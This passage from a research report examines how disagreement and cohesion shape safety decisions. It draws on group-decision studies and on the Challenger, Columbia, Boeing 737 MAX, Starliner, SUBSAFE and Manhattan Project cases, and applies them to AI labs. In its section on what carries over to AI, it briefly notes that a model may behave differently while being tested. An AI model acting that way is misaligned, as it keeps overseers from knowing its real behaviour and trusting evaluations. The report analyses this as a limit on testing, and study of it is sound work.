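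Procedure also matters, although the evidence is thinner. Callaway and Esser at first found no effect of cohesion or procedure on their groups. When they regrouped their data by how cohesive members said they felt, highly cohesive groups without a good decision procedure made the worst decisions, and moderately cohesive groups did best. This analysis deserves less trust because they devised it after seeing the data, but a real case fits it. The jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's trial on drug charges met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of its symptoms. Neck and Moorhead, who studied the case, attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working.

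Kameda and Sugimori found that groups required to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. If all ten teams had to approve a release, the rule itself might push the last hesitant team to give in.

Groupthink theory as a whole has not held up well. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and found none that supported the full chain from Janis's conditions through the symptoms to bad decisions. Few experiments had produced the bad decisions. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Esser is more sympathetic and suggests that experiments may have missed the effect because strangers in a laboratory never came to see themselves as a group. That is possible, and an AI lab with a strong sense of mission would be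 a good place to look for the effect. For now, the warnings about poor procedure and leaders who announce their preference have much better support than the claim that cohesion itself causes bad decisions.

### Facts that stay with one person

A group can also make a bad decision without anyone suppressing a doubt, because its members spend their time discussing what they all already know. Stasser and Titus (1985) explain the problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* with a small example that applies easily to an AI lab. Suppose three people must decide whether to release a model or wait. There are four reasons to release it (R1 to R4) and seven equally strong reasons to wait (W1 to W7), but nobody knows all eleven.

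| Person | Reasons to release | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | R1, R2, R3, R4 | W1, W2, W3 |
| Head of security | R1, R2, R3, R4 | W1, W4, W5 |
| Head of product | R1, R2, R3, R4 | W1, W6, W7 |
| All three together | 4 | 7 |

Each person knows four reasons to release and three to wait, so each arrives at the meeting in favour of release. If they pooled what they know, they would have seven reasons to wait and four to release. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the facts together support an option that no member can identify as better from her own share of them.

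Two things make discussion less likely to solve the problem. A reason is more likely to come up if three people know it than if only one does, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Suppose each person favours release and has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning each reason she knows for it, but only a 30 per cent chance of mentioning each reason she knows to wait. On average, the meeting will hear 3.5 of the four reasons to release and about 2.5 of the seven reasons to wait. Everyone leaves more confident in the wrong choice, even though nobody lied or kept quiet out of fear.

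Stasser and Titus tested this on students in groups of four, who had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and each rival had four. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person, so that a rival looked better. Together, the members still had every fact about A. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that 83 per cent of the fully informed groups chose A, but only 18 per cent of the groups with scattered information did.

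Groups in many later experiments have failed in the same way. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the information that not every member had at the start.

Familiarity can help groups pool what their members know. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. But when each person held some clues that nobody else had, groups in which at least some members knew each other did best, because they pooled their information while strangers combined their opinions. This is a point in favour of social cohesion in frontier labs, where people rarely all have the same information.

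*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the idea that people are less likely to overlook unshared facts when they think their task has a provably correct answer. A release decision rarely has one, because staff must weigh dangers against benefits and can't measure either well, so they can easily treat the meeting as a poll of opinions.

### Does disagreement bring the facts out?

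In one version of their experiment, Stasser and Titus gave two members of each group information that favoured candidate B and the other two information that favoured C. They expected the argument between the pairs to bring out the case for A. But only 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups in which everyone's information favoured B.

A 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues looked more encouraging. Groups of three had to choose among three options. Half of the groups found the right answer when all three members preferred different options at the start, compared with 5 per cent when one member disagreed with the other two and none when all three agreed. But if all three members prefer different options, one of them must already favour the right one, which may explain the result better than the disagreement does.

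Schulz-Hardt and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving 135 groups of three a choice of four job candidates, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups whose members began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded significantly more often, even when every preference was wrong, and more often still if somebody favoured the right candidate from the start. One dissenter helped as much as three-way disagreement. Disagreement helped mainly by making discussion more intense, but it also made discussion somewhat less biased towards facts that all the members knew or that suited their existing preferences.

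This is the best evidence here that dissent improves a group's decision, because the researchers could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right. It suggests that a lab researcher who opposes a release for a bad reason may still do some good if her objection leads a colleague to mention a test result that nobody else has seen.

Managers can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whatever she believes. This does not seem to bring the same benefit, though it seems better than nothing. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but their members also had more emotional conflict, which could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking.

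The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that sincere dissent works better than appointed dissent. In her account, people who meet a genuine minority view think more widely, including about options that neither side has proposed. In experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001, sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than appointed ones. People who know that a colleague is playing a part don't have to ask why she holds her view, and may feel pleased that they considered the other side. However, the experiments mostly measured what individuals thought or wrote, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that reading a dissenting opinion differs from arguing with the person who holds it.

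A lab that appoints a devil's advocate still gets some of the benefit of real dissent, particularly if nobody sincerely disagrees. But the role doesn't replace people who really object, who will also keep raising their objections after the meeting.

### When disagreement turns personal

Surveys of working teams, whose members must face each other again the next day, give a less favourable picture of conflict than experiments on dissent, which last an hour or so. De Dreu and Weingart pooled such research in *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (2003). As they expected, teams with more personal friction performed worse and had less satisfied members. Arguing about the work itself also went with clearly worse performance, although textbooks had taught that it helped.

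Nine years later, de Wit, Greer and Jehn repeated the analysis with many more studies. They also found that personal conflict did harm, as did disputes over procedures and responsibilities, but they did not find the strong negative effect of task conflict that the earlier analysis had reported. Task conflict was associated with better results when it had little connection with personal conflict, when the group consisted of top managers, or when the study measured decision quality or financial results. All three conditions are relevant to a lab, where a few senior people argue over releases and the quality of their decision is what matters.

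Much of the apparent contradiction between the surveys and the experiments comes from what they measure. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded people's preferences before they discussed them. Surveys usually ask members how much conflict their team has had, and they may not remember a dispute they settled in ten minutes. Members of a failing team may also remember more arguments because the team is failing. The "task conflict" reported in surveys therefore probably includes many disputes that had already gone wrong.

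Teams may also find it hard to keep task conflict purely about the task. An engineer who is told that her safety test is worthless may reasonably take the criticism of her work as criticism of her. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* notes that researchers have added another category, status conflict, which concerns people's relative standing within the team. A dispute about whose test should decide a release could easily be a status conflict as well as a task conflict.

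Personal and professional disputes become harder to separate when they divide an organisation's staff into the same groups. Researchers call such divisions faultlines. Suppose a lab's safety staff mostly came from universities, joined before it had any products and work on one floor, while its product staff came from large technology companies, joined later and work on another. These differences all separate the same two groups, so any argument is likely to become an argument between them. If the lab had the same mix of backgrounds spread across both floors and both jobs, an engineer would disagree with different colleagues at different times.

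Thatcher and Patel found in a 2011 meta-analysis that teams with stronger demographic faultlines had more task and relationship conflict, less cohesion, lower satisfaction and worse performance. Sex and race contributed more to those faultlines than occupational background did, and the effects were stronger in laboratory studies than in real workplaces. The findings concern demographic divisions in small teams, so applying them to a company that has split over the risks of AI involves some guesswork. A lab can still mix its safety and product staff in the same projects and offices, which takes little effort and would do some good even if faultlines turned out not to matter.

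### Speaking up and accidents

In a 1999 study, Amy Edmondson examined why some work teams at a manufacturing company learned from their mistakes and others did not. She measured psychological safety, or how safe members felt speaking up, and compared it with how often people asked for help, admitted errors and sought criticism. Teams with more psychological safety did these things more often, and teams that did them more often performed better. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion because members of a close group may be less willing to challenge one another.

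Her study was observational, and a team that performs well may find it easier to admit mistakes. It also concerned everyday learning, where a mistake usually wastes time or money. Still, it helps explain how group members might come to share the missing reasons in a hidden profile. If the head of testing expects ridicule for mentioning an odd result, her chance of raising it is even lower than 30 per cent.

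In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson found that wards with better leadership and relations among the nurses recorded more medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report them. If an AI lab counted how often its models misbehaved in testing, a rise could likewise mean that the models had become more dangerous or that employees had become more honest. A manager who rewarded teams for low counts would probably get fewer reports.

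Research on safety climate bears more directly on disasters. Safety climate is employees' shared impression of how much their organisation values safety, particularly when safety conflicts with speed. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires in workplaces such as factories, hospitals and building firms. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found that workers in better safety climates followed safety rules more closely and volunteered more for safety activities. The link with accidents was weak overall. It was most dependable in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards, which is the better order for testing whether climate prevents accidents.

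Injuries and safety climate also affect each other. Beus and colleagues found in 2010 that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt tend to conclude that their employer doesn't care about safety. A safety climate questionnaire is therefore less useful in a lab that hasn't had a disaster, since employees may report an excellent climate only because nothing terrible has happened yet.

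### From teams of four to a lab of thousands

Almost all of these groups were much smaller than a frontier lab. The existing groups whose size Mullen and Copper examined had between 3 and 20 members, and the link between cohesion and performance was weaker in the larger ones. The same numbers may not apply to a lab of several thousand people.

Small groups do make many of a lab's safety decisions, however. An advisory group, a board committee or a handful of executives is close in size to the student groups in the experiments, and has the same trouble with scattered facts and forceful leaders. It can also lack facts entirely, unlike the groups in a hidden-profile experiment, where someone in the room knows each fact. The engineer who saw an odd result may be four levels below the committee, and its members can't bring that result out in discussion if none of them knows about it.

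The effect of safety habits on rare disasters is harder to measure. Factories have enough injuries for researchers to compare a good climate with a bad one. Suppose better habits would halve a lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over 20 years, a lab with those habits would have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 67 per cent for a lab without them. More often than not, both labs would avoid catastrophe, and their records would look the same. Researchers can study smaller failures instead, such as ignored test results or safeguards switched off without permission, but they would still have to guess how closely those failures are related to the risk of catastrophe.

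Sincere dissent is probably also rarer in an AI lab than in an experiment because the stakes are higher. A student who argues for the wrong candidate in an experiment loses nothing, but an employee who opposes a release may lose a promotion or a friendship, or delay a product worth billions. Experiments with mild threats, such as a videotaped performance, don't show whether a frightening risk would make people speak more freely or cling to the group.

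The hidden-profile experiments also required the group to agree on one answer, and no member could act alone while the others were still talking. Disagreement could therefore only prolong the discussion, which gave people more time to mention what they knew. In a lab where one team can release a model by itself, that team may do so before anyone mentions a fact it lacks.

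## How has internal disagreement affected safety in spaceflight, aviation and submarines?

Accident inquiries examine disagreements about deadly risks among experts who had worked together for years, whereas experiments on dissent involve short meetings and small stakes. Investigators can also compel testimony and documents, so they often learn who objected, to whom, and what happened next, which outsiders rarely learn about an AI lab.

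### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the company's work.

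On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the flight with the coldest seals so far, they had been at 53°F (12°C), and a worrying amount of hot gas had got past the first seal. Boisjoly wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that his memory of inspecting the damaged hardware drove him to oppose the launch. He and his colleagues feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

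The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from almost everyone involved in the decision to launch. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend launching either.

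Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning. Lawrence Mulloy, who was in charge of the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. At that point Thiokol could have halted the launch by standing by its recommendation.

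Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted the line for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against a launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights, but both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend a launch.

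Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The burden of proof can decide a case like this by itself. If everyone agrees that the evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a company will wait if it has to prove that the launch is safe, but go ahead if it has to prove that the launch will fail.

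When Thiokol came back on the line, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people at Marshall had not heard the argument in Utah, so they didn't know that engineers there still objected. Reinartz's deputy had suggested taking the issue to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather in the booster recovery area and didn't mention the seals. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

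### Were the engineers silenced?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves and recommended launching Challenger at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This partly supports the popular story that engineers knew Challenger would explode and their bosses silenced them. But Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he had had his say, and that managers were entitled to listen to an engineer and then decide. He made his case to Marshall's managers as well as his own, but it never reached the more senior NASA officials who approved the launch.

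The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). For years, boosters had come back with O-ring damage that the original design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, found that some margin of safety remained and agreed to fly again. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who objected in January 1986 had taken part in it, and most of the people involved believed they were following the rules.

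Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides information without anyone deciding to conceal it. NASA had several levels of review, and each passed a shorter summary to the one above. Some of the Commission's evidence fits this description well. Before six flights in a row, Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings, and the senior managers didn't know that the restriction existed. Since his office no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, it filed no anomaly reports that might have alerted them.

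The Commission was harsher than Vaughan. It thought Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. Better managers might solve the problem the Commission described, but if Vaughan was right, they would probably drift in the same way as their predecessors. Her explanation accounts better for the years before the accident, when dozens of people made similar judgements, but less well for Thiokol's private meeting, where four managers recommended a launch without mentioning the objections they had just heard from their engineers.

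The engineers also made their case badly. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's charts concentrated on flights with damage. The Commission compared all the earlier flights and found damage on all four below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 above it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a per cent. Thiokol and NASA had all these figures between them, but nobody put them together in the few hours available. An AI researcher who objects to a release may likewise need a few days and some help with the data more than permission to speak.

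### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later, on 1 February 2003, and its seven astronauts died. During the flight, NASA's engineers had tried to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had made three separate, unsuccessful requests for pictures of the shuttle's wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked for the source of one request, found nobody who would call the pictures a mandatory requirement, and stopped the inquiry to the Defense Department. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the group assessing the damage, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering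 on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it to the managers.

The Board noticed that the engineers again had to prove the flight was unsafe. This time the demand was circular, because they needed the photographs to show that the damage was serious enough to justify requesting them. Letting a team request information is also much less risky than letting it launch or cancel a flight. If any one of ten teams could have ordered the photographs, a mistaken order would at worst have wasted some effort and annoyed the Air Force.

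NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but mostly said nothing. The Board found that their funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended making an independent authority, not funded by the shuttle programme, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. At the Board's request, NASA also assessed whether it could have rescued the crew. If it had learned of the damage early in the flight, it might have launched the shuttle Atlantis, which was nearly ready. The rescue would have been very risky, but it would have given the crew some chance of survival.

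### Pressure and divided loyalty at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had strong financial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, also attributes the company's neglect of safety work on MCAS to business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS was safe because a version of it was already flying on a military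 tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways.

Challenger's engineers had argued with their managers as a group, but at Boeing different people knew different parts of the problem. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found no sign that Boeing shared this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The committee also found that a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that MCAS was never assessed as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents.

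Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's work. The FAA lets manufacturers appoint staff to check designs on its behalf, and the manufacturers pay these staff and decide their promotions. Boeing's appointees had formal power to withhold approval, but using it could damage their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role saw potential for undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

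Boeing later changed the arrangement. Fortune (2024) reported that a panel of experts advising the FAA thought the changes had reduced but not eliminated the chance of retaliation against employees who reported safety problems. The panel studied the company's safety culture and did not investigate the MAX crashes, so its findings can't show what caused them.

### Did the merger with McDonnell Douglas cause it?

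Many people trace Boeing's failure to its 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. In this account, the smaller company's cost-cutting executives took over a firm that engineers had run. Some evidence supports this. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive, and said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran more like a business. In 2001, Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners.

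But Boeing decided to build the MAX 14 years after the merger, and much else had changed by then. The most immediate pressure came from Airbus, which had begun selling a more efficient version of its A320 and was about to win a large order from American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer. The FAA had also given manufacturers more control over those of their employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, was an engineer who had spent his whole career at Boeing.

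Boeing also had fatal crashes before the merger, including two in 1991 and 1994 that investigators blamed on a rudder fault in the 737. The official inquiries into the MAX examined its design and certification, and didn't try to separate the effect of the merger from other factors. The merger probably made Boeing's leaders more willing to press for savings, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it caused the MAX crashes. For an AI lab, the incentives on the people who approve a system are probably a better guide to safety than the history of the lab's executives.

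### Starliner and an argument that ended safely

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and the crew temporarily could not fully control its movement. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked, but NASA and Boeing argued for the rest of the summer about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule.

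In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight, based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that interviewees remembered yelling in meetings and people who simply disliked each other. Some thought that managers from Boeing and from NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which was responsible for the contract, were lobbying for the capsule rather than analysing its condition. One compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Engineers said they had too little time to study the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the crew's return was decided that day. Some also felt that they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, as their predecessors had had to do with Challenger and Columbia.

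Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators of the Starliner incident found that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded and that leaders were "overly risk-tolerant". One official quoted by the journalist Roulette complained that there was no clear way to deal with conflict. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had signalled that they expected the astronauts to return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed.

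NASA made this worse by not formally declaring a mishap when the thrusters failed. According to SpaceQ, NASA's outside safety panel thought the lack of a declaration left staff confused about who owned the risk and who had authority to decide. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

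Even so, NASA made the cautious decision to bring Starliner home empty in September 2024. A thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone aboard. A bitterly divided group had reached what looks like the right answer. It helped that NASA could keep its astronauts off the capsule even if Boeing disagreed. Wilmore and Williams were also fairly safe on the station and could wait for a seat on a capsule built by Boeing's competitor, SpaceX, so there was more time to decide than the Thiokol engineers had, with one evening to make their case.

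NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Investigators blamed this wish for the programme's willingness to accept more risk, which was one of their main conclusions. SpaceX's role complicates that conclusion, because NASA could do without Starliner that summer thanks to having a second provider already. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended competition and redundancy in the same letter in which he criticised excessive advocacy for Starliner (NASASpaceflight, 2026). By September 2026 the agency and Boeing were planning more crewed flights, according to *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), so the pressure to make the capsule succeed has not gone away.

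Outsiders got a very different impression at the time. In September 2024, The Space Review reported that NASA officials described the return decision as unanimous. The manager of the Commercial Crew Program said the discussion had been tense but not a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) said the episode had highlighted NASA's strong cultural foundation for weighing risks to the crew. People may well have agreed at the last meeting after fighting for weeks, and interviewees may remember the worst days best. Isaacman was also criticising decisions made under his predecessor, which is easier than criticising his own. But if an expert panel with regular access to NASA could miss so much hostility, the public can learn very little from an AI lab's calm statement about its latest release.

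### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise. In response, it created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep a submarine watertight or let it surface after flooding.

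Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains the programme in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The programme's central idea is to divide authority among three groups. The programme manager is responsible for delivering the submarine on time and within budget. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides which engineering options are acceptable, and the programme manager can choose only among those. A third group, responsible for safety and quality, checks that the work meets the standards and that there is evidence that it does.

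Suppose a shipyard has lost the inspection record for a weld on a seawater pipe, and the submarine is due to sail on Friday. In most organisations, the programme manager could decide that the weld is very probably fine. Under SUBSAFE, she can ask the technical authority whether another test would be acceptable, but she can't waive the standard herself, and the safety staff won't certify the submarine until they see the result. If nobody can produce evidence that the weld is sound, the Navy treats it as unsound, however confident people are. SUBSAFE sets this burden of proof in advance, whereas at NASA it shifted during a tense phone call.

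The three groups have different jobs and will often disagree, but this doesn't threaten the organisation because everyone wants the submarine to come back. Annual training includes the story of the Thresher so that new staff understand what the paperwork is for. The groups have strong task cohesion, and dissent is part of their job, so nobody has to be brave to delay a sailing over a missing record.

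SUBSAFE's record is impressive. Navy witnesses told Congress in 2003 that the service had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the earlier losses involved primitive boats or happened during the world wars. Only three, including the Thresher, came between 1946 and 1963. But even at that rate, about one every six years, the Navy would have lost nine or ten submarines since the Scorpion, and it has lost none. Better technology and a smaller fleet must explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines over the same decades, though they differed from the US Navy in many other ways.

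Dividing authority among three independent groups doesn't guarantee honest evidence, because all three can approve a bad part if they rely on the same false record. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for the Navy's submarines. No submarine sank as a result, and she pleaded guilty in 2021.

### Can an organisation be reliable enough?

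SUBSAFE fits the findings of researchers, many at the University of California, Berkeley, who began studying what they called high-reliability organisations in the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station, all of which had far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. They found that people there worried constantly about small failures, backed one another up and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. In a story often told in this literature, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and his superiors commended him.

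The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought an organisation running such a system has contradictory needs. It needs people on the spot who can use their own judgement to handle unforeseen interactions, but it also needs strict central control to handle fast-moving failures. Extra safeguards may not help either, because they add more parts that can interact.

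Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear forces. He had expected the evidence to favour the optimists, since the military had made great efforts to prevent accidents and no weapon had ever exploded by mistake. But he found a long series of close calls, some of which the safeguards themselves had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal to take off instead of the sabotage alarm. Pilots were already moving nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway when an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that organisations tended to describe such events as proof that their safeguards worked, which made it harder to learn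 from them.

An extra safeguard may have prevented a disaster during the same crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine in the area their agreement would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Much of this account relies on what crew members remembered decades later, so the details are uncertain. If it is accurate, the outcome depended on a third person who could say no and whose judgement was independent of the other two.

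The two theories are less opposed than they seem. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers handle aircraft every day and learn within minutes whether they have made a mistake, so they get a lot of practice. The people who run a nuclear arsenal get no such practice with the event they most want to avoid. Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any accident can look inevitable afterwards. He did not consider Challenger a normal accident, because people had foreseen the danger and managers had overruled them. Handling disagreement better can prevent accidents like that one, but it can't do much about a failure that nobody has thought of.

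### What carries over to AI

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that failed, so it can exaggerate the danger of overruling an objection. The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two crews. Suppose, purely for illustration, that engineers raised serious objections before 40 of those flights, including the two that were lost, and managers overruled them every time. The other 38 of those 40 would have landed safely, and nobody would have held an inquiry into the objections. Flights with an overruled objection would have had a 5 per cent risk of disaster, compared with zero for flights without one. That is a good reason to take objections seriously, but someone who read only about Challenger and Columbia would conclude that overruling one nearly always leads to disaster.

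Inquiries are also better at finding warnings that were ignored than dangers that nobody raised. An angry memo stays in the files, but a united team that overlooked a danger leaves no record of it, and investigators may put the accident down to bad luck. Accident reports therefore probably overstate the role of division and understate that of shared blind spots. SUBSAFE helps correct for this because it has mostly succeeded, but it is only one programme, and people study it because of its record.

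AI labs also differ from these organisations in ways that make their disagreements harder to settle. A shipyard can pressurise a pipe and see whether it leaks. A lab can test a model for dangerous behaviour, but finding none doesn't show that there is none, especially if the model behaves differently during tests. The head of testing and the head of product can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results.

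Labs also change their systems much faster. NASA took several years and two dozen flights to get used to damaged O-rings, while a lab that releases a model every few months could get used to a new kind of misbehaviour within a year. Its staff would have less time to study each incident but more chances to notice a trend. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it after release, unless the weights are public, whereas no one could recall Challenger after lift-off.

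Kroll and colleagues think AI researchers exaggerate how new their problems are. They think accidents come from rushed work, bad incentives and cultures that discourage bad news, whatever the technology, so labs should learn from older industries instead of inventing their own approach to safety. They recommend senior safety roles, honest reviews of near misses and rewards for habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". They also reject the idea of hypothetical future AI as a disaster in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues are far more worried about such a disaster, and they put more faith in audits and several layers of defence. Kroll and colleagues suspect that audits of a model can become a ritual that nobody has shown to reduce risk. But both groups cite Challenger and argue that a lab's culture and structure affect how safe its systems are. Their agreement counts in favour of this claim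 because their views of AI are so different.

Kroll and colleagues are persuasive about how organisations fail, but less so about how to tell when an AI system is safe enough. SUBSAFE's technical authority enforces standards that the Navy developed over decades, so a programme manager who dislikes a ruling can read the standard behind it. AI has no equivalent standards that the whole industry accepts. A lab could copy the Navy's separation of powers, but its technical authority would have to write many of the standards while applying them, and a product lead who lost an argument could fairly object that the ruling was only another researcher's opinion.

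## How did division and unity affect the nuclear weapons projects?

The people who built the first nuclear weapons argued about whether their work should continue and what governments should do with it. Shuttle engineers and shipyard staff seldom faced those questions, so the bomb projects in some ways resemble a frontier lab more closely. Division and unity affected how quickly the projects produced weapons, how long the designs stayed secret and how good the advice to governments was. There is much less evidence that they changed anyone's decision to use a bomb.

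### What held the Manhattan Project together

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant people learned only what they needed for their own jobs.

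The scientists who knew about the bomb shared a strong purpose. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that American scientists had pushed for the bomb mainly because they knew that Germans were working on one and that the German government would have no scruples about using it.

Secrecy kept other workers from sharing that purpose. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, the young physicist Richard Feynman supervised soldiers who did calculations without knowing what they were for. He recalled that they solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the project, they solved nine in three months, partly by inventing better methods. Feynman liked a good story and told this one three decades later, so the numbers are rough.

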